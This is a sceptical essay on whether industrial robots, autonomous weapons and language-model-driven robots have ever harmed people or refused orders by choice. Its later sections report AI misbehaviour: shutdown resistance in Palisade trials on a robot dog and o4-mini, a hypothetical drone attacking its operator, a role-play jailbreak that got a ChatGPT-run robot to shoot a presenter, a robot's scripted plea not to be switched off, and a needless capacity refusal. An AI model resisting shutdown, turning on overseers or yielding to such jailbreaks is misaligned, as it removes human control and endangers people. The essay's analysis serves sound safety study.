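A control log would probably settle the 14-minute difference and might show whether the robot stopped by itself. But the articles also give different dates for the labour ministry's order to stop work at the site. One gives the day of the accident, and the other gives the day the man died, four days later. If the later date is right, staff may have reset or used the robot in the meantime, so investigators would need to check whether anyone had overwritten its records.

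Police called their version a presumption, and the investigation was still open on 28 September. Neither account mentions a lockout. In a strict lockout, each person who goes in puts their own padlock on the power switch and keeps the key, so the colleague couldn't have restarted the robot until the man came out and removed his padlock.

### When the worker wanted the machine to run

In an American case from 29 March 2018, lockout would not have suited the task because the worker needed to see the robots move. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's summary. A 63-year-old employee entered a robot cell (the enclosed area where robots work), adjusted a sensor, and told the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The employee watched three robots complete two cycles without trouble, then entered one robot's area during the third.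 That robot came down and pushed the employee's head onto a fixture with a sharp probe.

Everybody involved expected this restart, unlike the one in Goseong. The summary doesn't record why the employee stepped in or whether the third cycle matched the first two, though nothing in it suggests that the robot did anything new. OSHA's summary of a June 2017 injury, which The Machine Record also reproduces, has even less detail. A robot "cycled" while a worker was adjusting guide rails inside its cell, and pinned the worker against a conveyor. The robot could have been waiting for a signal that the worker accidentally triggered, or somebody could have pressed a button. Investigators of self-driving car crashes can often use much more detailed data.

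Michael Sherry, a 32-year-old technician at the robotics company Scott Technology in Dunedin, New Zealand, also died while working on a machine with its power on. The Otago Daily Times (2026) describes the accident based on a summary of facts by WorkSafe, the national regulator. On 24 April 2025, Sherry was looking for a fault in a machine that pulls the pelts off sheep carcasses. He had climbed a platform ladder to reach an electrical box about three metres up, on top of the machine's moving carriage. He was using the circuit breaker and disconnecting and reconnecting wires when the carriage moved towards him at about 30 cm per second and crushed his chest against the frame. Nobody else was in the workshop.

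A week earlier, two workers from another firm, Scarlett Hydraulics, had installed a hose kit, and during that work a wrongly configured valve was installed in the hydraulic system. WorkSafe called this "a major factor" in the death and accepted that Scott Technology neither knew about the valve nor could have controlled it. Scott Technology still pleaded guilty in September 2026 to failing to ensure its workers' safety. WorkSafe said the company could have moved the electrical box out of the crush zone, and that nobody had started the company's procedure for work on live hazardous machinery.

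A carriage moving at 30 cm per second takes about 1.7 seconds to cover half a metre, and it doesn't need much energy to kill. If it weighed 200 kg, which is an invented figure, its energy would be

½ × 200 × 0.3² = 9 joules

or about a third of the lowest estimate given earlier for a G1's kick. The danger in such a machine comes mainly from hydraulics that keep pushing after contact. The speed of a machine in a film is therefore a poor guide to how badly it could hurt someone.

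### The Tesla engineer in Austin

The story of an injury at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, has changed in retelling. An Infobae subheading calls it a robot's attack on an engineer, although the same article attributes such episodes to technical faults or programming errors. Witnesses told The Information, a technology news site, that a robot built to move aluminium parts pinned a software engineer and sank its metal claws into his back and arm. The injury report sent to the authorities lists a cut on his left hand.

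The two accounts may both be true, because an injury form can record one wound and omit others. But only the cut is documented, and the account of the claws comes from witnesses quoted by a news site. If a robot doing its normal job closed its gripper on a person where a piece of aluminium should have been, it would look like an attack.

According to Infobae, the accident happened because somebody had forgotten to switch off one of three robots on the line. Another worker pressed the emergency stop. This is another case of a person working within reach of a machine that still had power.

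The accident almost certainly happened in 2021, although Infobae dates it to 2023, the year The Information published its story. In December 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained that the media had dragged up an injury from two years earlier, and other coverage at the time dated the injury report to 2021. Musk also said that the machine was an ordinary industrial arm, to counter suggestions that it was the humanoid Optimus. The wrong year makes it easier to mistake the arm for Optimus, since Tesla had no working Optimus in 2021.

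Details can also change slightly when official sources retell an incident. According to NIOSH's 1984 alert, the back end of the robot pinned the die-cast operator, but according to Layne's one-sentence summary, the robot's arm struck him.

### Did any machine depart from its program by choice?

In most of these cases, a person came within a robot's reach to repair, clean or check something. The robot still had power, or someone turned its power back on, and it moved. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) also found that accidents with industrial robots in Japan happened most often when people entered the working area for maintenance and inspection.

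This pattern doesn't by itself rule out that a robot chose to strike. A robot bolted to the floor inside a fence can only hit people who enter, and most of them are there to maintain the robot, so the victims would be much the same whether or not it aimed at them.

The 41 deaths Layne identified are too few to rule out deliberate acts by robots. Even if inspectors had fully investigated every death and found no deliberate act, by a standard rule of thumb that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ 41, or 7%. The inspectors also did not look for deliberate acts, so their not reporting one is weaker evidence than a finding that there was none.

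The stronger argument is that the fifth link fails because a conventional industrial robot's software has no decision process that could have selected the contrary act. The software moves the robot through stored positions and waits for signals such as "part in place". A sensor may stop the robot when someone approaches, but the robot usually has no other input that represents a person, and it has no way to weigh an instruction against some other goal.

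The best candidates for a robot acting against instructions are accidents in which it seems to have made the wrong movement. In 1987 a Japanese Labour Ministry official said that ten people had died in robot accidents in nine years, six of them when robots moved unexpectedly, for example by turning left instead of right. *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, the Associated Press report, doesn't describe the robots' programs. A movement can surprise a worker who has forgotten the next step in the program, even though the robot is following the program exactly. If an electrical fault sent the arm the wrong way, the robot departed from its program, but not by choice. The official attributed the deaths to malfunctions and incorrect operation.

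The death of Wanda Holbrook, a technician at a trailer-hitch factory in Ionia, Michigan, comes closest to a robot leaving its place to reach someone. *When Robots Kill Workers, Who's Held Accountable* (2017), an article by the law firm Sommers Schwartz, says that in 2015 a robot malfunctioned, entered the area where she was doing maintenance and crushed her skull. Her husband sued the companies that had made and installed the equipment, but the article reports no official finding. It says the robot was loading a hitch assembly into a machine that already held one, which suggests that a loading routine ran at the wrong time or with wrong information about whether the machine was empty, rather than that the robot was targeting Holbrook.

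In Dunedin, the wrongly configured valve may well have made the carriage move without a command from its electrical controls. The machine's designers wouldn't have intended that, but the movement would have come from a configuration error, not a decision by the machine.

The seven mobile robots in Layne's count are harder to dismiss as a group, because a driverless vehicle does select between stopping and going based on its sensor readings. In one accident he describes, a worker was removing a piece of debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. If the debris had been blocking a sensor, removing it may have made the path appear clear and caused the forklift to move. Nothing in the description suggests that anyone had ordered it to stay still.

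None of these cases contains evidence that a robot chose to depart from its program. Layne says the robots involved in the deaths were mostly traditional industrial robots. The conclusion doesn't automatically apply to robots whose planners process instructions in words, because they have at least some of the machinery for such a choice that the robots in these cases lacked.

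## Has a weapon attacked people without an order?

The factory machines had no software for choosing a victim, but some weapons are designed to select their own targets. "Without an order" can therefore mean two different things. The weapon may have chosen what to hit after somebody launched it for that purpose, as when a drone finds and destroys an enemy truck by itself. Or it may have attacked people its users didn't want it to attack, as when a gun turns and fires at its own crew, though a broken part may be the reason.

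Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross on how autonomous weapons work. After someone activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and then dive onto any air-defence radar it detects. A loose definition of autonomous weapons would also include land mines.

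Nobody chooses the final target in such an attack, so the second of the five links may well hold. But the user wanted the weapon to attack targets of that kind. Unless somebody also gave it a contrary instruction, the fourth link fails because the weapon did not act against any instruction.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. The claim that it hunted people on its own comes from a 548-page report (S/2021/229) by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, dated 8 March 2021. The relevant paragraphs, which Rešlová's casebook reprints, cover an offensive that began in late March 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

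The panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The panel's wording doesn't establish that anyone used the autonomous mode, because a drone that doesn't require a link to its operator may still have had one throughout the attack. The word "or" also leaves unclear which weapon struck which convoy. A later paragraph mentions "significant casualties", and James Vincent of The Verge, whose analysis Rešlová also reprints, took these to be Haftar's soldiers. But in the panel's sentence, the casualties are Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, which presumably had crews. The Lieber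 Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise notes that the panel did not say for certain that such a system had killed anyone.

Some of the press coverage acknowledged the uncertainty. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether any soldiers had died. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentioned deaths in its headline but qualified the claim with "may". The headline of The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* added "without being instructed to", which differs from the panel's statement that people had programmed the drones to attack.

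STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks targets autonomously and said an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish official, Demir, as saying Turkey's armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. Even if Turkish troops always followed that procedure, we still wouldn't know what the drone can do without a button press, or how Libyan users operated it. STM had also advertised algorithms for engaging "stationary or mobile targets", including people, and it had a commercial reason to promote this ability as well as a legal reason to deny that anyone had used it.

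Weapons researchers disagreed about what the paragraph meant. Zachary Kallenborn, who helped bring it to public attention, thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning selected the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. He also noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it would be hard to attribute a death to any one weapon. McDonald's reading is closer to the text. It remains unclear whether the Kargu-2 attacked anyone autonomously in Libya, and the panel never suggested that it disobeyed instructions.

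### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired on its own side during an exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch had turned the gun into a "berserker".

The first accounts were wrong about something quite basic. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a computerised gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until its two 250-round magazines were empty. Four days after the accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the burst had lasted one-eighth of a second, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). To empty both magazines in that time, the gun would have had to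 fire

500 ÷ 0.125 = 4,000 rounds per second

which is far beyond any such weapon. The Register nevertheless combined the two versions and wrote that the gun fired for an eighth of a second before it ran out of ammunition.

The minister's figure is consistent with the number of deaths. The gun's shells were explosive, and the eight guns stood 20 metres apart in a line facing north, so a gun that turned sideways would have pointed along the row at the other crews. Lekota also said that technicians had finished repairing the gun just before the accident.

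Investigators considered software, mechanical failure and human negligence as possible causes. ITWeb reported early on that the military was looking into a software glitch, although the military's spokesman already assumed a mechanical problem. In January 2008 Lekota presented the findings of a military board of inquiry led by a retired general, Johan Jooste. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) and *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) report that the board blamed a mechanical failure where a selector lever connected to the mechanism that turns the gun sideways. In its report, the army described a sheared spring pin about the size of a matchstick and accused the manufacturer of keeping the weakness secret.

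The armed forces had an interest in this result because it cleared their people of negligence. A soldiers' union had already demanded that independent ballistics experts check all similar guns, according to Sowetan (2007). But a separate police investigation also found a mechanical error. Critics instead blamed poor training and safety procedures. In none of these explanations did the gun choose to fire at its crew, so the fifth link fails whichever is right.

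### Armed robots in Iraq

In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. These were small tracked vehicles with machine guns, and a soldier operated them by remote control. In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, explained at a robotics conference why the Army had stopped using them. Popular Mechanics quoted him as saying "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move".

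Wind River's *Killer Robots or Killer Headlines?* points out that the article gave no details of the circumstances, but other writers supplied them. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) said the robot had "apparently attempted" to aim at the soldiers around it. Fahey, as quoted, mentions movement but no direction or target.

According to *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), the correction came from manufacturer Foster-Miller and the Army's program manager, who both said that the robots were still in Iraq but the Army was not using them. Gizmodo reports that Foster-Miller dismissed the whole story as "an urban legend".

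That dismissal went too far. National Defense, a defence-industry magazine, reports Fahey's fuller explanation that the turret had moved without a command, the gun had never fired by itself, and "everybody lost confidence in it". Uncommanded movement is a serious fault in an armed machine, and the soldiers were right to worry about it. But it isn't evidence of aiming, because the barrel of a turret swinging round among friendly troops may well point at somebody on the way.

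### The drone that "killed" its operator

Of the stories here, only Hamilton's describes a machine disobeying in order to achieve its goal. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. According to PolitiFact's summary, he described a simulated drone that had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. In his account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it responded to "no-go" decisions by attacking the operator. When the trainers taught it not to do that, it attacked the communication tower the operator was using.

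The reported attack did not happen, even in simulation. The Air Force denied running such a simulation, and on 2 June 2023 the society added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment". Vice (2023) changed its story and headline twice within seven hours, once after the denial and again after the society's statement.

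We can still check the story's reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose the drone can strike ten missile sites for 10 points each, and the operator would forbid four of the strikes. The table shows the drone's score under two firing rules.

| What the drone does | It may fire unless it hears "no" | It can fire only after it hears "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 0 |
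| Kills the operator, with a 100-point penalty | 0 | −100 |
| Destroys the tower that carries the orders | 100 | 0 |

Under the first rule, a penalty for killing the operator makes the tower the better target, as in Hamilton's account. Under the second, a drone that silenced the operator could no longer get permission to fire. The story therefore depends on a design that treats silence as permission. The drone's software would also need to represent the operator or the tower and be able to select them as targets. These are good reasons to design the firing rule carefully, but they aren't evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

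### Drones without a link in Ukraine

Jamming has given both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. Usually, a pilot selects the target and software steers the drone on the final approach. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that struck a Russian tank in November 2025 after its link had failed. A person had chosen the tank, and the software completed the attack. The account is brief, but there is little reason to doubt it because the technology is so widespread.

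The boldest claim is about a 2024 test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, which became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones had gone to the front in "Terminator mode", with orders to attack whatever they found in a certain area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) puts the number of quadcopters at ten. Niles writes in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that there was no video feed, so the company sent piloted drones afterwards, which found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

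Nobody watched the drones select or hit anything. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so artillery or another drone could have killed the two men, and these reports don't mention any pictures of the area from before the attack. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, which could give him a reason to exaggerate, but he was also admitting to something that Ukraine officially prohibits, which a salesman might prefer to avoid. The military didn't answer New Scientist's questions, and other officials said that humans make the final decision. McAuliffe adds that it is uncertain whether the drones selected targets independently at all, because they were reportedly pre-programmed.

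Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies its report with "if confirmed". But the AI-written summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, although the claim still rested on one man's account.

The evidence is much better for a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports the findings of Ukrainian officials and a forensic team. People had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and near the station its software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall before reaching its target.

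The officials relied on evidence from the drones, which had no antennas and carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the US company Nvidia. Its memory wasn't encrypted, so the officials could read stored terrain images for navigation and code for recognising targets such as propane tanks. New York Times reporters saw debris from two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin. But the account of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side.

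As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, the missing antenna alone would not prove that the drone chose its target, because the drone could have flown a pre-programmed route. Some invented probabilities illustrate how much each clue adds. Assume that one piloted drone in 20 uses a fibre-optic cable and so lacks an antenna, and that a drone without a pilot never has an antenna. Assume also that officials would report target-recognition code in 90% of cases where the drone selected its own target and, through error or exaggeration, in 10% of cases where it did not.

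| Explanation | Before the evidence | After "no antenna" | After the report about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steered it to the target | 60% | 7% | 2% |
| It flew to fixed coordinates | 30% | 70% | 24% |
| Its software selected the target | 10% | 23% | 73% |

The missing antenna mostly rules out a pilot. The evidence for self-targeting comes from the code, and it depends on the officials having read and described that code correctly. If they would report such code in 30% of the other cases instead of 10%, the final figure falls from 73% to about 48%. An independent examination of the module's memory would therefore be far more useful than additional photographs of the same computer, which Russia also uses in other weapons.

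The summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to Kramer, people selected the station and the drone missed its target. McAuliffe's phrase, "partial autonomy", is more accurate.

McAuliffe also covers two claims about more independent drones. Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer with AI software in Russia's V2U drones, and versions from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that could select targets without contact with a pilot. He was in a position to know, but an official's statement is hard to check without footage or a log.

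| Claim | Who chose the target? | Grade of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tank strike after link loss, November 2025 | A person | Moderate: one brief account of a common technique |
| Russian V2U drones, 2025 | Software, reportedly | Moderate for the ability, weak for any particular strike |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People chose the station; software reportedly chose the object | Moderate to strong: physical evidence, but only one side has described the code |
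| Ukrainian drone in Crimea | Software, reportedly | Weak: a statement by a former minister |
| "Terminator mode", 2024 | Software, reportedly | Weak: the developer's account and a later search of the area |

None of these claims involves disobedience. A drone without a receiver can't disobey an order to turn back, because it can't receive one. But an expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. If the software mistook a friendly truck for an enemy one, journalists might well report that the drone had turned on its own side.

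### Why can't outsiders check?

Wreckage shows what hit the target, but seldom whether a person or software selected it. Kallenborn said of the Libyan case, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". A drone with the same explosive does much the same damage in either mode, and the explosion may destroy the computer that could have shown which mode was used. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, as in Zaporizhzhia. Even then, software that can select a target may have been switched off during the flight.

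A piloted strike usually produces video and a record of the pilot's commands, which an army can keep secret. A strike by a drone with no link to a pilot may produce neither. Small Wars Journal warns that this lack of records makes violations of the law of war harder to verify and easier to deny. Any log stored on the drone is normally lost with it or captured by the enemy, who then decides which parts to publish.

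The people with the best access to the evidence also tend to have an interest in the answer. A manufacturer can attract buyers by claiming that its drone needs no pilot, and an army can frighten its enemy with the same claim. The side under attack can use it to portray its opponent as reckless. After an unlawful strike, the attacker may prefer to blame the software, while the manufacturer has reason to insist that a person ordered the strike. An outside investigator should therefore give most weight to evidence that others can examine, such as a copy of the drone's recovered memory, and much less to an announcement or a denial.

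## Has a robot run by a language model refused an order?

Several robots run by language models have refused orders. Most of the documented refusals resulted from rules or training imposed by people, or from the model's mistakes about the robot's body. A robot dog came closer to defiance in a laboratory trial, but researchers disagree about how to interpret such results.

### Robots built to refuse

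Some engineers want robots to turn down certain orders. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task. If it has no procedure for making coffee, it should say so.
2. Capacity: its body can do the task. A robot with a broken arm can't lift a box, even if it knows how.
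3. Goal priority and timing: it can do the task now. A robot that is delivering medicine may have to finish that first.
4. Social role and obligation: the person has the standing to give the order. A hospital robot need not leave the ward because a visitor tells it to.
5. Normative permissibility: the task breaks no rule of conduct, such as a rule against causing harm.

A robot that lacks the knowledge, the ability or the time can't carry out the order, so turning it down is hardly disobedience. Role and permissibility matter more here, because a robot may decline on those grounds a task it could easily do. Briggs and Scheutz combine them in one rule:

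obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a task as a goal if it has an obligation to do the task and no rule permits it to leave the task undone. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation for ordinary tasks, but certain reserved tasks require an administrator's wish. Another rule permits the robot to leave a task undone if doing it might harm someone or the robot itself.

In a research demonstration, a NAO robot stood at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no floor ahead, and it replied that it couldn't because there was no support. The person repeated the order. The robot had now stored the fact that there was no support, so its software rejected the order without trying it, and the robot said that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked.

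The safety rule allows exceptions, and the promise evidently supplied one. Nothing in the published dialogue suggests that the robot checked whether the person could really catch it. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that the robot reversed two of the laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which put obedience above a robot's own safety. It did so only until somebody offered to catch it. A British tabloid nevertheless called the work "terrifying", according to Slate's *When should a robot say no to its human owner?*

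People had deliberately written the rule that produced this refusal. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that robots must be able to reject commands that could cause harm.

### A plea not to be switched off

Researchers can also script a robot's protest to see how people respond. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with a NAO robot. The participants planned a week of activities with it and answered its questions on topics such as pizza and pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

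With about half of the participants, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. The researchers had written the words in advance, and an experimenter in another room secretly chose what the robot said and when.

| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who left it on | 13 of 43 (30%) | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Average hesitation after a friendly conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
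| Average hesitation after a task-only conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The hesitation times cover only people who pressed the button. The average was longest when a task-only conversation was followed by a plea. The researchers suggest this may be because the sudden emotion clashed with the robot's earlier manner. A few very slow people probably account for much of the high average, since the standard deviation in that group was 15.4 seconds.

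The robot did not refuse an order, because nobody gave it one, and it had no means of keeping itself on. Some people who left it on gave reasons other than sympathy: they said that they had a free choice, were curious about what it would do next, or feared doing something wrong. Still, a recorded sentence changed what many people did. A witness who reports that a robot "didn't want" to be switched off may therefore be sincere but describing scripted behavior.

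### How often does a household order simply fail?

A language-model planner can turn down a request without a written rule telling it to, but it can also get a request wrong in many more ways. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a small wheeled robot with a camera, a map and a tray. The model chose one action at a time, such as driving, turning, taking a photograph or sending a message. Each model attempted each of six tasks five times, for a total of 180 trials.

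The table adds up the models' results. For comparison, three people controlled the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance.

| Task | Successful model trials | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find parcels near the exit | 19 of 30 | 100% |
| Say which parcel holds the butter | 13 of 30 | 100% |
| Notice that the person has left their desk | 0 of 30 | 100% |
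| Wait until the person has taken the butter | 3 of 30 | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in several short drives | 6 of 30 | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 8 of 30 | 100% |

The models failed in 131 of the 180 trials, or 73%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its trials, while the people completed an average of 95%. Sharrock and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and sorted the failures into five groups, none of which was defiance: trouble with tools, space, social cues, images and small movements.

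Some of these failures would look like defiance to a bystander. In one trial, the order was to deliver the butter and then go back to charge. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could confirm taking it. The order did not include an instruction to wait, and the human operators sometimes failed this task too, but a person reaching for the tray might think the robot was teasing them. During development, a model trying to photograph some stairs to warn people about them steered so badly that the robot drove off the edge.

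A few of the refusals were real. Llama 4 Maverick declined to fetch butter because it had no arms, although it had been told that people would put things on its tray. In Briggs and Scheutz's terms, it rejected the order on grounds of capacity, but it did have the capacity. Gemini 2.5 Pro once answered "pass the butter" with lines based on a cartoon robot that has the same job, and didn't do the task. GPT-5, when asked to describe what was on a colleague's desk, said that for security reasons it wouldn't read out the text on an open laptop. This refusal came from its training and was sensible, but the model then told the person exactly where to find the laptop.

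The most alarming text came from an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, during an accidental fault. The battery was running down, the charging dock had malfunctioned, and the model kept receiving the order to dock. After more than 20 rounds, it wrote that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos" and quoted "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave", the computer HAL's refusal of an order in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Earlier entries show the model attempting to dock and getting a timeout error, and later ones include a musical about docking. The robot couldn't charge because the dock was broken, though a screenshot of the alarming text alone would look like a confession. The researchers couldn't reproduce this behavior with newer models.

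Butter-Bench has only five trials per task for each model, all on one robot in one place, and the models date from 2025. DigiTimes quotes one of the researchers, Lukas Petersson, as saying in 2025 that "LLMs are not ready to be robots". Newer models are far better at some of this work. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team, which had help from an older Claude model, but the dog still failed to fetch the ball. So an investigator who knows only that a language model's robot didn't do as it was told should still suspect incompetence first.

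### The robot that shot a YouTuber

In December 2025 the YouTube channel InsideAI published a video in which a humanoid robot called Max fires a pellet gun at the presenter. ChatGPT supplies the robot's side of the conversation. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* gives the exchange in full. The presenter invites Max to shoot him, and it says it doesn't want to. He then says he will turn off all AI, including Max, unless it shoots. It still doesn't, and says its safety features prevent it from harming him. Finally he asks it to play a robot that would like to shoot him. It agrees, and the robot shoots him in the chest.

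Lam (2025), in *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded*, says that the man Max shot was not injured. Lam presents the threat and the role play as a single change of tactics, which could suggest that Max fired to save itself. In PC Gamer's transcript, the threat comes before the role play and fails.

Max did refuse requests in this video, but it fired the shot because the presenter had asked it to. The robot could be said to have disobeyed OpenAI, which trains ChatGPT not to help people cause harm. That safeguard failed, and a safeguard that a single sentence can remove is a serious problem in a machine holding a gun. But the person who said the sentence was trying to remove the safeguard, much as the promise to catch the NAO ended its refusal to walk.

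It isn't clear how much of the shooting ChatGPT controlled. PC Gamer says that a human was "helping to send commands" without interfering with the model's instructions. ChatGPT could say "Sure!", but something else had to turn that answer into raising the arm and pulling the trigger, and viewers can't tell what the helper contributed without a log. The channel also made the scene for an audience, and the video got more than one million views, according to Lam. As with Erbai in the Shanghai showroom, the people who arranged the scene made the decisive request. Buckley's headline, *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation*, nevertheless attributes the override to ChatGPT.

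### The robot dog and the shutdown button

According to Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a patrolling robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

Ten trials are very few, so the true rate could be well above or below 30%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates by collecting every true rate that would put the observed result within a set number of standard errors. For an observed share p in n trials, the ends of the range are

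(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 of 10 this becomes

(0.3 + 0.192 ± 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096)) ÷ 1.384

or about 11% to 60%. The same sum for 52 of 100 gives about 42% to 62%. The results therefore don't show that the model resisted less often on the real robot. If its true rate there were also 52%, it would still resist in three or fewer of ten trials about 14% of the time. The intervals allow only for chance, however. They don't indicate what would happen with another model, another task or differently worded instructions.

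The dispute centres on the wording of the instructions. In September 2025 Palisade Research had reported similar behaviour in models working on a computer, without a robot. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained it better than self-preservation. They argued that the model had been told both to finish a task and to allow shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority.

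A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, tested whether OpenAI's model o4-mini would resist being shut down. The model had to solve arithmetic problems and was warned that its machine was about to shut down. Under Palisade Research's original instructions, it interfered with the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs. The participant then rewrote the instructions to put shutdown above everything else, and the model interfered in none of another 100 runs. The write-up reports a standard error of zero for the second result, but the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 4%, so the model might still interfere in rare cases.

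The drop to zero is good evidence against a strong drive to stay on, because clearer wording alone shouldn't remove such a drive. But the original instructions weren't very ambiguous. Most people would have understood a request to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. A model that complies only when told that shutdown takes priority over everything else is unsafe, even if it has no drive to stay on.

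Palisade Research also says that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance rarer in the simulated robot trials but did not end it. Of the results here, this is the closest to defiance, because the model sometimes acted against an instruction that covered the case. A button press is weaker evidence of an order, unless someone has told the planner that it must accept the result.

None of this establishes self-preservation, because a planner may resist being turned off in order to finish the patrol a person assigned it. Researchers could test this by pressing the button after the patrol is over. If the model was only trying to finish its work, it should then let the robot shut down. Continued resistance would be harder to explain without some preference for staying on.

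### Do incidents with software agents apply to robots?

In 2026 AI laboratories documented software agents that had acted outside their authorisation. The same kind of model can plan a robot's actions. Many robots on sale still play back stored routines, so Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* overgeneralises when it says that the robots moving into homes and hospitals run on "foundation models", the internet-trained AI behind chatbots, instead of fixed code. But if a model tends to work around restrictions that block its task, putting it in a robot won't remove that tendency.

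This may happen less often in robots than in software agents, because a plan that a software agent would complete may fail at the first step in a robot. A software agent can try a command, read the result and try again within seconds. A robot's planner may misread the pictures from its camera, and the robot may miss a doorway. The planner can also choose only from the actions its builders provide. The robot in Butter-Bench could do little more than drive, look, send messages and recharge.

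If today's robots seldom overstep their orders, the reason may be as much that they are clumsy as that they are obedient. That protection will weaken as the models improve, because the skills a robot needs to deliver butter reliably would also help it carry out a plan that nobody authorised. Sharrock and colleagues also expect the stakes to rise once robots are competent enough for wide use.

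## Which records show who or what was in control?

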